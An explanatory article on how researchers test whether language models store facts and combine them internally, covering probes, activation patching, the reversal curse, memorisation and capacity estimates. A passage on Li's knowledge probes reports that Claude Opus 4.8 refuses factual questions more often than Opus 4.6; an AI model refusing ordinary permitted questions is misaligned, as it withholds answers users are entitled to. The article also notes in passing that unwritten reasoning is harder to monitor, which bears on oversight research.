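# How researchers test whether a language model stores facts and combines them internally

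## Stored facts, combined facts and the parts of a model that handle them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training on a very large body of writing sets its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The trained model can then answer many factual questions without looking anything up. Researchers have developed tests to find out whether the model stores the facts it gives in these answers, and whether it can combine two facts internally when a question requires both.

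The unfinished sentence "In the year Scarlett Johansson was born, the Summer Olympics were held in the country of" is adapted from the running example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024). A person would recall that Johansson, an American actress, was born in 1984 and that the 1984 Games took place in Los Angeles, and would write "the United States". A model that completes the sentence correctly may have combined these facts in a similar way, but it could also have reached the answer in at least three other ways.

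The model may hold the combination as a single fact, with a direct link from the person to the host country and no year in between. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats it as an open question whether models break such a query into single steps or encode the combined relation directly. The model may also simply associate the two names, since "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" appear together in many documents for reasons unrelated to the Olympics. Or it may guess, since the United States has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country and would be a good answer even if the model ignored the name. Associating and guessing are both shortcuts, ways to reach the right answer without recalling and combining the facts the question was meant to require. Yang and colleagues' rules for building their test set would exclude this question because Johansson was born in the United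 States.

These routes are not mutually exclusive. In an earlier paper, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) expect a model's prediction to draw on several pathways at once, from matching words that often occur together to reasoning in steps. There may therefore be no clear answer to whether a model reasoned or guessed on a given prompt.

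Whether a model combines stored facts or stores the combination itself affects how it responds to corrections. Suppose a developer corrects a person's birth year in a model's parameters, then asks which country hosted the Olympics that person's birth year. The answer should change if the model works out the host country from the year, but it will stay the same if the model stores the combination separately. The difference also matters somewhat for safety, because reasoning that leaves no written trace is harder to monitor.

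### Notation, and where the research came from

Researchers usually write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Scarlett Johansson, birth year, 1984). Treating the relation as a function turns this into r1(e1) = e2, where e1 is Johansson, r1 is "birth year" and e2 is 1984. A second fact is r2(e2) = e3, where r2 is "host country of the Summer Olympics" and e3 is the United States. The question "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" combines the two facts and is written as r2(r1(e1)). Each application of a relation is a hop, so this is a two-hop question. Johansson is the head entity, 1984 is the bridge entity (a year counts as an entity here), and the United States is the answer entity. The question never names the bridge entity. Because a function has one value for each input, test builders prefer relations such as "birth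 year" or "mother" to ones such as "child", which may have several correct answers.

The triplets come from knowledge bases, which are databases of facts in this form. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked how well a language model could serve as a knowledge base. They turned triplets into sentences with a gap and collected them in a benchmark. They counted a model as knowing the fact (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it could fill the gap in "Dante was born in ___" correctly. This defines knowledge by output alone. Much later work on stored facts either refines that definition or looks for the fact inside the model.

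Combined facts became a separate subject of study when Press and colleagues (2022) asked the GPT-3 family of models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic matters. The models often failed a question even though they could answer both of its parts, which is now called the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found the gap again in newer models and on a wider range of tasks. It is also easy to reproduce on a small scale. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between one and two billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains written for the study. Qwen3-1.7B answered all 20 first hops and all 20 second hops, but only 12 of the combined questions in their first phrasing. Twenty chains are too few for a reliable rate. The typical mistake was to give the bridge entity, which is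 the answer to the first hop. For example, when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, a model would answer "Denmark". Perhaps it completed the first hop and stopped, or perhaps "Denmark" is just the word most strongly associated with "Hamlet". Researchers look inside the model because the answer alone can't show which explanation is right.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all these models are transformers, the type of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises all of them. The vector at a given token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. A model with 32 layers that reads 20 tokens therefore produces 640 hidden states, and a researcher might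 look for "1984" in any of them.

Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which works on each position separately. A head gives a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, mixes information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the current hidden state. Later positions get no weight because the model has to predict each token from the tokens before it. The MLP multiplies the vector at each position by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve factual knowledge.

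Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the work of one layer as a sum. Leaving out some details, for a given token:

h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the contribution of that layer's attention heads, and f(l) is the contribution of its MLP. Each component adds its contribution to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Because the contributions are added together, researchers can test a component by removing or replacing its contribution and letting the rest of the computation run.

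The output layer comes after the last layer. It multiplies the last token's final hidden state by a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives a score for each possible next token, and the output layer then converts the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Two features of this design affect every test of combined facts. First, hidden states can depend only on the text so far, which at "born" in the Johansson sentence is "In the year Scarlett Johansson was born". If the model works out the year at all, this is a natural place for it to appear, well before the sentence mentions the Olympics. Second, the model makes its prediction at the final word, "of", so attention heads would have to carry the year, or something derived from it, to that word.

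The other feature is that information only moves up the stack while the model processes a prompt. If the model works out the year only in a late layer, it has few layers left to look up the host country and cannot go back to the earlier ones. A model that writes "1984" before it answers avoids this limit, since the written token goes back in at the first layer and passes through the whole network. Such written steps are called a chain of thought. Combining the facts in hidden states alone, without writing an intermediate step, is called latent reasoning. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) call it implicit reasoning in their survey, *Opening the Black Box*.

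The parameters are the entries of all these matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every prompt. The model computes hidden states as it processes a prompt, so they vary with the prompt. A stored fact must therefore be in the parameters. A hidden state can contain information that the model retrieved from its parameters, but it can also contain information that the prompt supplied. If the prompt says that Johansson was born in 1984, finding "1984" in a hidden state is not evidence that the model stores that fact.

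### Four claims about one answer

Suppose a model completes the sentence with "the United States". A researcher might claim that the model answers correctly, that the year 1984 can be decoded from its hidden states, that it uses this information to produce the answer, or that particular parameters hold the fact about Johansson's birth. Reports of what a model "knows" often switch between these claims, but each claim needs a different test, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the next.

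Researchers can show that the model answers correctly by asking it the question, preferably in several wordings, along with the two single-hop questions. They can also remove the name ("In the year the person was born, ...") and see whether the model still answers "the United States", in which case it may have been guessing. These controls narrow down the explanations, but they examine only the model's answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* that a single accuracy figure cannot distinguish memorised knowledge from reasoning.

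Researchers can test the claim about decoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states. They would collect the hidden states at "born" for many people, train the classifier to predict birth years from them, and test it on people it has not seen. If it does well, the hidden states contain information about the year in a form that this classifier can detect. According to Wang and colleagues, low accuracy means only that this probe did not reliably recover the information from this prompt at this token position, and the information may still be there in another form.

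A model can answer a question correctly even when researchers cannot decode the intermediate step from its hidden states. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined Llama 3 (3B), a model with three billion parameters, on questions that it answered correctly. They used the logit lens, which applies the output layer to earlier hidden states to see which words those states make most likely. The English opposite was clearly detectable when the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, but the director was not detectable when it had to give the birth year of a film's director. This does not prove that the director was absent. Across tasks, the presence of the intermediate step was only weakly related to accuracy, so researchers cannot reliably infer from a correct answer how the model reached it.

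Even when a probe finds a property in a model's hidden states, the model may not use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this problem to the method. The researcher trains the probe separately, after the model is finished, and the probe's score measures a correlation between hidden states and the property. He describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property was useless for the task, but a probe could still learn to predict it from the models' hidden states.

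A researcher has to interfere with the information to show that the model uses it. Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another run and measures the effect on the output. For example, a researcher could run the Johansson sentence with the name of someone born in 1980, save the hidden state at "born", and insert it into the original run. If the answer moves from the United States towards the Soviet Union, which hosted the 1980 Games, the inserted state carried something that the answer depends on. Ablation is a cruder method that switches off a component to see what the model can no longer do.

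Probes and interventions can give different results when applied to the same model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's internal activity into separate features, in a task where the model judged factual statements truthfully or deceptively. Some features mattered to both a probe and the model's output, while others mattered only to the probe. Switching off the shared features flipped the output far more often than switching off an equal number of probe-only or random features. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects, where each token represents part of the image. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the tokens that covered the objects, but patching those tokens did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, patching them flipped the prediction, although a probe recovered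 little about the count. These were vision models, so the pattern across layers may not hold for language models, but the distinction between what a probe can read and what affects the output still applies.

Results from interventions can also be misleading. A patch may disturb a signal at a position that only relays it. If switching off a component changes nothing, other components may have compensated for it, which researchers call the hydra effect.

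The claim that particular parameters hold the fact is stronger still. Suppose that patching the hidden state at "born" after layer 15 changes the answer. The year was evidently in that hidden state, but the parameters that supplied it could be in any of the first 15 layers. To locate them, a researcher has to disable some parameters, or edit them so that the model gives a new birth year, and then check that other facts about Johansson and other people's birth years stay the same. Even a successful edit does not prove that the fact was stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) objects that many studies validate a location by editing there and watching the behaviour change, which does not show that the edit had to be made there or works best there. A researcher might write a false birth year into a layer that had no part in storing the true one, and the model could still output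 the false year.

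## Testing from its answers whether a model knows a fact

Researchers test whether a model knows a fact by asking for it and scoring the answer. They first decide which facts to use, how many wordings to try, which answers to accept as correct, and how often the model must answer correctly. Any of these decisions can change the result for the same model.

### Preparing the questions

A good test fact has a single answer, does not change over time, and is hard to guess. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, drew their facts from Wikipedia and discarded a fact if any of its questions was ambiguous, which reduced about 5,000 candidates to 2,150. Shared names are a common source of ambiguity. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, flagged 89 of 1,400 questions, nearly all because the name in the question belonged to more than one person or thing.

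The researcher then turns each triplet into several sentences or questions that ask for the same thing. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, assembled 328 such patterns for 38 relations and called the collection ParaRel. One of the models they tested was BERT-large, the larger version of a 2018 Google model that fills in hidden words in a text. Given "was born in", it correctly placed the birth of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw in Amsterdam. With "is native to" it answered "Madagascar", and with "is a ...-born person" it answered "Luxembourg". A researcher who used only the first pattern would conclude that BERT knows the fact. (The second pattern is perhaps unfair, since people use "native to" mostly of plants and animals.)

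The model can answer by completing a sentence, replying to a question or choosing from a list. Assistants such as ChatGPT are further trained to answer questions, and they may continue an unfinished sentence plausibly without mentioning the fact. Different formats may also rely on partly separate parameters.

Finally, the researcher lists acceptable variants of each answer, such as "the United States", "the US" and "America". LAMA, the benchmark that Petroni and colleagues released in 2019, accepted only one word per fact. When BERT-large gave the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes as "Labour", the answer counted as wrong because the database had "Labor". Li instead uses a second language model to grade the answers, as do Calderon and colleagues, whose grader also labels answers at the wrong level of detail, such as a country instead of a city. Those answers count neither for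 nor against the model.

### Scoring the answers

Under exact match, an answer is correct if the model's output is the expected string or one of its variants. This works even with models whose developers do not release output probabilities, but it gives no partial credit. Suppose the correct answer is "1984" and the model outputs the year with the higher probability. It gets full credit if it gives "1984" a probability of 0.41 and "1985" a probability of 0.40, but none if those probabilities are swapped. Refusals also lower the score. In Li's test, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 73.5% of questions correctly, while the newer Opus 4.8 answered only 61.9% correctly. Li attributes the drop mainly to more frequent refusals, not to lost knowledge.

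A researcher who can see the output probabilities can measure how likely the model was to give the correct answer. For an answer made of tokens t1, t2 and so on, this is a product:

P(answer | prompt) = P(t1 | prompt) × P(t2 | prompt, t1) × ...

The product of the answer's token probabilities can reveal partial knowledge that exact match misses, but a low value is hard to interpret. The model may have divided its probability among several names for the same country, or put much of it on another way to begin the answer, such as "a small town in". Long answers also score lower than short ones, since every extra token multiplies the result by a number no greater than one. A high value may only mean the answer is a common word.

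Researchers can also rank the correct answer against alternatives. In the largest part of LAMA, BERT-large ranked the correct word first among some 21,000 words for 32.3% of facts, in the top ten for about 60% and in the top hundred for about 80%. Some researchers allow only plausible alternatives, such as cities for a birthplace. This excludes irrelevant continuations, but the result then depends on the list, and some answer will rank first even if the model has not stored the fact.

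Multiple choice has the same weakness. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about events after the release of the OLMo 2 models. They kept only the questions that three of these models got wrong in all 11 attempts without answer options. Given options, the smallest model still chose correctly about a third of the time and the largest about 44% of the time. The models could hardly have stored these facts, so they must have picked the right option by plausibility or luck.

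Whatever the score, the researcher needs a threshold. Calderon and colleagues sample eight answers to each question and compute

g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. The model passes a question if g(q) is above 0.5. It "knows" the fact only if it passes four questions, two that ask for the object and two that ask for the subject.

### Controls for guessing

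The prompt "Adam Doe was born in" may lead a model to answer "London", simply because "born in" and "London" often occur together. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give this example of prompt bias. To detect it, a researcher can remove the subject, ask again and compare the two probabilities:

log P(answer | subject, relation) − log P(answer | relation)

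If the difference is close to zero, the subject's name contributed little to the answer. A large difference shows that the name affected the answer, but the model may still know nothing about the person. For example, it may guess that Kye Ji-Su is a citizen of South Korea because the name sounds Korean. Removing the name cannot expose such a guess. A better control is to replace the name with a similar one for an invented person, since the model cannot have stored facts about someone who does not exist.

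Such guesses are common in the data researchers use. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that researchers often use to study how models recall facts. They judged that 510 of these completions probably relied on such cues. Other researchers have removed the easy items from LAMA. *CoLAKE* (2020) compares several models on the full benchmark and on the harder subset, and the best score on LAMA's largest part falls from 32.5% to 23.3% without the easy items. These filters also remove facts that a model knows. A model may well have learned where Astrid Lindgren was born, even though it could also guess Sweden from her name.

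*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) instead inserts a negation into the sentence. A model that completes both "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ..." with "fly" is matching words that often occur together. According to Elazar and colleagues, studies of negation found that models tend to produce both a fact and its denial.

For multiple choice, researchers can correct the overall accuracy for chance. If a is the accuracy and c the accuracy expected from guessing, the corrected score is

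(a − c) / (1 − c)

With four options, c is 0.25, so an accuracy of 70% becomes 60%. The formula assumes that a model without the fact picks at random, but Ye and colleagues' results make this doubtful.

Open questions have no fixed chance level, but a researcher can instead use the score from always giving the most common answer for the relation. On LAMA's largest part, that score is 22.0%, while BERT-large scores 32.3%. The same formula then gives an estimate that BERT-large knows about 13% of the facts. This estimate is low because it assumes that BERT-large gives the most common answer whenever it does not know the fact.

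### One fact in five wordings

Suppose a researcher tests whether a model knows that Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984. All figures in this table are invented.

| Wording | Most likely answer | Probability of "1984" | Probability of "1984" without the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlett Johansson was born in the year | 1984 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| The birth year of Scarlett Johansson is | 1984 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
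| Scarlett Johansson's year of birth is | 1984 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| In what year was Scarlett Johansson born? | 1984 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Scarlett Johansson, the actress born in | 1985 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The model gives the right answer by exact match in four of the five wordings. It counts as knowing the fact if the researcher requires one correct wording or a majority, but not all five. If a wording counts only when the probability of "1984" is above 0.5, only two wordings pass, so the model also fails the majority test. A test that accepts any answer ranked in the top three is more lenient. If "1984" ranks second in the wording the model gets wrong, all five wordings pass.

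The last column shows that even with the worst wording, Johansson's name makes "1984" eleven times as likely. The model has evidently linked her to the year, or at least linked her name to something that suggests it, but the link is not always strong enough to produce the answer.

The right threshold depends on how the researcher will use the result. Someone selecting facts for two-hop questions should set it high. Otherwise a model may fail a two-hop question because it could not recall one of the facts, and the failure will look like an inability to combine them.

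### How the tests developed

Petroni and colleagues wrote one template by hand for each relation in LAMA's database of Wikidata facts. They argued that this measures a lower bound on what a model knows, because another wording might succeed where theirs failed. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes later work in which more varied prompts raised BERT's scores. But a score on LAMA also includes correct guesses, so it is not strictly a lower bound. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) warns that a prompt optimised by computer may fit the benchmark's distribution of answers, which can produce more correct guesses. LAMA's one-word gaps suited BERT, but current assistants write free text, so researchers now sample whole answers and grade them.

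Elazar and colleagues reused LAMA's facts and limited the possible answers to valid ones for each relation. BERT-large answered correctly for 65.7% of facts in at least one wording, 48.1% in LAMA's original wording, and 29.5% in every wording. The share of facts the model counts as knowing therefore depends heavily on how many wordings it must answer correctly.

They also measured consistency, the share of pairs of wordings that receive the same answer, right or wrong. BERT-large reached 61.1%. This measure is strict because a single different answer creates several mismatched pairs. In the invented example above, four of the five answers agree, but only six of the ten pairs do. Consistency alone is not evidence of knowledge, since a program that always gives the most common answer for a relation is perfectly consistent but right only 23.1% of the time.

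*The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) introduced a revised version of the paraphrase set. Researchers have also made consistency one of their criteria for knowledge. Saynova and colleagues tested the newer Llama 2 models with ParaRel's wordings and counted a prediction as confident only if it was among the top three for at least five wordings.

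Models also know common facts better than rare ones. Early evidence was indirect, because researchers could not see the training text of most models. Saynova and colleagues report that Mallen and colleagues (2023) used Wikipedia page views as a substitute and found that models are less likely to know facts about less popular subjects. Petroni and colleagues had earlier counted mentions of subjects and objects in an approximation of BERT's training text. BERT's accuracy rose with mentions of the object but not with mentions of the subject, as one would expect if it often guessed a familiar object.

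Researchers can now count how often an entity appears in a model's training text, at least for the few models whose training data is public. Ye and colleagues searched the training text of OLMo 2 and compared frequent entities with entities that appear exactly once. On questions drawn from this text, the largest model scored 80% or more, about twice its score on questions about later events. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had removed every question about later events that a model could answer unaided.

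Calderon and colleagues instead conclude that models store most rare facts but have trouble recalling them. They gave each model the Wikipedia passage that leads up to a fact and counted the fact as "encoded" if the model could supply the missing object, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without written or hidden reasoning steps. The encoding rate was only a few percentage points lower for rare facts than for popular ones, while the recall rate was often more than 25 points lower.

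However, the definitions could produce much of this pattern. A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of two questions, but knows it only if it passes all four of another set. Suppose a model passes each question independently, with probability 0.9 for popular facts and 0.8 for rare ones. It would then encode 99% of popular facts and 96% of rare ones, but know only 66% of popular facts and 41% of rare ones. Real failures on the same fact are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but the percentage of facts encoded is not directly comparable to the percentage known.

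### The reversal curse

LAMA and ParaRel test only whether a model can give the object of a triplet. Berglund, Tong and colleagues tested in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) whether a model that learns a fact in one direction can also answer in the other. They fine-tuned GPT-3, continuing its training on a small set of new texts about invented people, with sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They used GPT-4 to generate the names and descriptions, then paired them at random. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that this avoids any overlap with what the model had already learned.

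The facts were divided into three groups of 30. In the first group, the name always came before the description, and in the second it always came after. The third group used both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases per order. The researchers then asked the model about the facts in the first two groups, using new wordings.

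When the description came first in training, GPT-3 gave the correct name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the correct description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. Exact-match scoring could have missed a weak trace of the fact, so the researchers also compared probabilities. For facts trained with the name first, a prompt with the description made the correct name no more likely than a random one. This held for models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

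The failure concerns facts learned in training. If the prompt itself contains "A is B", models can infer "B is A" without difficulty.

Berglund and colleagues looked for the same effect in real facts. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. The researchers say this evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on. They also asked the reverse question only where GPT-4 had already answered the first one correctly, so some drop was likely anyway. GPT-4 may also have avoided questions about private individuals, though Llama models that had not been trained as assistants showed the same asymmetry.

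The main cause of the reversal curse seems to be next-token prediction. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" rewards a model for predicting B after A, but not for predicting A after B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training only on forward facts leaves the parameters for the reverse association at zero.

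Experiments with other training methods support this. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) trained BERT to fill gaps in sentences about invented celebrities, and it answered 86.4% of reverse questions correctly. Gemma 3, an ordinary next-token model, reached 45.0% when each training text contained a sentence with gaps followed by the full sentence. Both fell to 0% when the gaps never covered the entity that the reverse question asks for, so a model apparently has to be trained to predict that entity from the rest of the sentence.

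Even the successful models did not seem to store a single fact that they could use in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the models' hidden activity for a fact and its reverse, and found the two far apart. A linear probe also failed to find a distinctive step that led from a fact to its reverse. They conclude that the models had probably stored two separate entries, though their probe could have missed a more complicated connection.

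Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may occur in only one order. To address this, they train on each text a second time with the word order reversed but names kept intact. Diffusion language models, which do not write strictly from left to right, may also have the problem, as *DiffER* (2026) proposes a remedy for them.

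The reversal curse is weaker in current models than in the experiment with invented people. Calderon and colleagues found that large models still answered reverse questions less well than direct ones, but recognised the right answer in a list equally well for both. They take this as evidence that the models store the reverse fact but cannot retrieve it. A simpler explanation may be that a list of options puts the subject back into the prompt, so the model can start from each candidate and use the association it learned in the forward direction. Reasoning before answering also helped, perhaps because it lets a model write down candidates and check them in a similar way.

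A correct answer to "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" is evidence only that the model can recall the fact from son to mother. Before using a fact in a two-hop question, researchers should test it in the same direction as the hop.

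## Separating memorised passages from usable facts and measuring how much a model holds

A model may complete "Scarlett Johansson was born in" with "1984" because it has memorised a sentence from its training text, but fail when someone asks for her birth year in another way. Researchers therefore distinguish passages a model can reproduce from facts it can use. They have also tried to estimate how much factual knowledge a model of a given size can hold.

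### Two definitions of memorisation

To test for extractable memorisation, a researcher takes a passage from the training text and splits it into a prefix p and a continuation s, for example of 50 tokens each. The passage is extractable if the model, given p and choosing the most likely token at every step, outputs exactly s. Over n passages, the extractable share is

(1/n) × Σ 1[f(pᵢ) = sᵢ]

where f(pᵢ) is the model's output for the i-th prefix, and 1[...] equals 1 if the output matches the continuation and 0 if it does not. The researcher needs to be able to prompt the model and needs passages that were certainly in its training text, but does not need its parameters. Longer prefixes usually make more passages extractable, so a result means little without the prefix length. The test also counts passages that a model could continue without ever having seen them, such as a list of the numbers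 from 1 to 100.

Counterfactual memorisation avoids this problem by comparing models that had a passage x in their training set with models that did not:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

Here S is a random part of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M measures how well that model does on x, for instance the share of tokens it predicts correctly. E is the average over many choices of S. If models predict 95% of the passage's tokens correctly when they have trained on it and 30% when they have not, the passage's counterfactual memorisation is 0.65. For the list of numbers it is about zero, because any competent model can continue the list without having trained on it.

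Measuring this requires control over training. The same set of models can be used for every passage, because each passage is in some of the random subsets and missing from others, but calculating the averages still requires many training runs. Those runs are too expensive for a model as large as today's assistants, and impossible for anyone outside the company that trains it.

A model can store a fact even when the value is low. A page that gives Johansson's birth year would score close to zero because many other pages give it too. Neither definition requires the model to answer a question about the passage.

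### Biographies that a model could recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a model that has memorised a text can also answer questions about it. They invented 100,000 people with unique names and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They chose these attributes at random, except that the place of work depends on the employer. A model can therefore hardly guess the answers, and no question about these people can have appeared in its training text by accident. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same biographies to separate the recall of facts from reasoning.

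In the basic version, each person has one biography of six sentences in a fixed order. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and uses "she" in every later sentence. Each sentence follows one of about 50 templates.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on these biographies alone, for 540 passes. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The training data included the biographies of everyone in the test, but no questions about them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

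The model had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. It predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy when given the preceding text, and after fine-tuning it answered nearly all the questions it had trained on. But it answered only 9.7% of questions correctly about the half of the people left out of fine-tuning. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, probably because the birth date always came directly after the name. A larger model, with 682 million parameters, also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

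The researchers then gave each person five biographies that stated the same facts in different words and in a different order. With the same model and training settings, accuracy on the test questions rose from 9.7% to 96.6%. Adding a French translation instead raised accuracy to only about 40%, and shuffling the sentences of a single biography once, without adding another version, lowered it.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a nearly linear probe to predict each attribute from the model's last hidden layer at several points in the biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the probe identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model seems to have learned that a person with a particular birth date, birth city and university works for Meta. That is enough to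 recite the biography, but not to answer a question that gives only the person's name. When the model had trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the probe could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before any of them had appeared in the text. If the order keeps changing, the person's name is the only reliable clue to what comes next, so the model has to link each attribute to the name.

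Mixing questions into the training text from the start also helped. When the researchers included questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though it saw only one biography of each person. It first learned the facts from the questions and only later connected them to the biographies. However, about 80% of the entries in this mixture were questions, far more than in a real model's training text.

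These experiments used small models and very artificial texts. *How do language models learn facts?* considers it established that small models trained on the biographies store and use knowledge much as large ones do, and Allen-Zhu and Li mention that another group confirmed their results on Llama-7B. Real training text also describes well-known people in many ways, unlike the basic version of the biographies. Giving some of the invented people varied biographies even improved the answers about people who had only one. But a rare fact may occur in just one or two similar sentences. This could partly explain why the models Calderon and colleagues tested could often supply a rare fact when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, but not when asked a question.

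### How many bits a parameter can hold

A fact's size in bits depends on how many answers were possible. If n answers are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂(n) bits. The invented people have 67,200 possible birth dates, so each date takes about 16 bits. The other attributes have between 100 and 1,000 possible values, or roughly 7 to 10 bits each, except the place of work, which adds nothing because it follows from the employer. Excluding names, the facts about all 100,000 people total about five million bits.

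In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated from several such datasets that a model can store up to 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the model with 124 million parameters could store 248 million bits, about fifty times what the attributes required, so it did not fail the questions for lack of capacity.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the estimate gives

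8 billion × 2 bits = 16 billion bits = 2 billion bytes = 2 gigabytes

since a byte is 8 bits. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, the model itself is a file of 16 gigabytes, so the facts would account for an eighth of it. That may not sound like much, but facts are compact. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

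This is a capacity, and a real model may hold far less. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the amount depends on how long the model trains, how much of the training text is worthless, and how the model is designed. They estimate 1.4 bits per parameter for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce the capacity below 2 bits per parameter, so models do not seem to need the full precision of their parameters to store facts.

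Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models, which would be 3.6 gigabytes for the model with 8 billion parameters. They separate what a model retains about its particular training examples from what it has learned about the data in general, and measure the capacity for the first on random strings, where there is nothing general to learn. They count any information that helps to reconstruct the strings, whether or not it could ever be used to answer a question. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the information in fact triplets, and report that models can use this knowledge flexibly in later tasks. The difference matters for the model that could recite the biographies but not answer questions about them, because Morris and colleagues' method would count it as having stored a great deal.

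### Estimating the size of closed models from rare facts

If every fact takes up parameters, the number of facts a model stores sets a minimum for its size. Li uses this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. The 1,400 questions cover facts that a model cannot work out, such as the year a little-known museum opened. Storing the exact year takes about 9 bits, even if the model can narrow it down to the last 500 years or so.

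Li sorted the questions into seven levels of difficulty with the help of six reference models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question's level depends on which reference model is the first to answer it, and the hardest level contains those that none could answer. He then tested 93 open models of known size and fitted a line:

A = α × log₁₀(N) + β

A is the model's average score over the seven levels and N is its number of parameters in billions. The slope α is 0.159, so a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 percentage points higher. Solving for N gives an estimate for a closed model:

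N = 10^((A − β) / α)

Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores among the open models. To check the method, Li left out one model at a time, fitted the line to the other 92 and predicted the size of the missing one. Half the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of three. The worst prediction, for an Nvidia model with 70 billion parameters, was seven times too high. Li estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

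Because the scale is logarithmic, a change of one percentage point in the score changes the estimated size by about 16%. The method estimates 236 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8, whose frequent refusals lower its score, and 1.3 trillion for Opus 4.6. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds. The method also assumes that developers train on roughly similar data. The largest estimates are mostly extrapolation, because only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than a trillion parameters.

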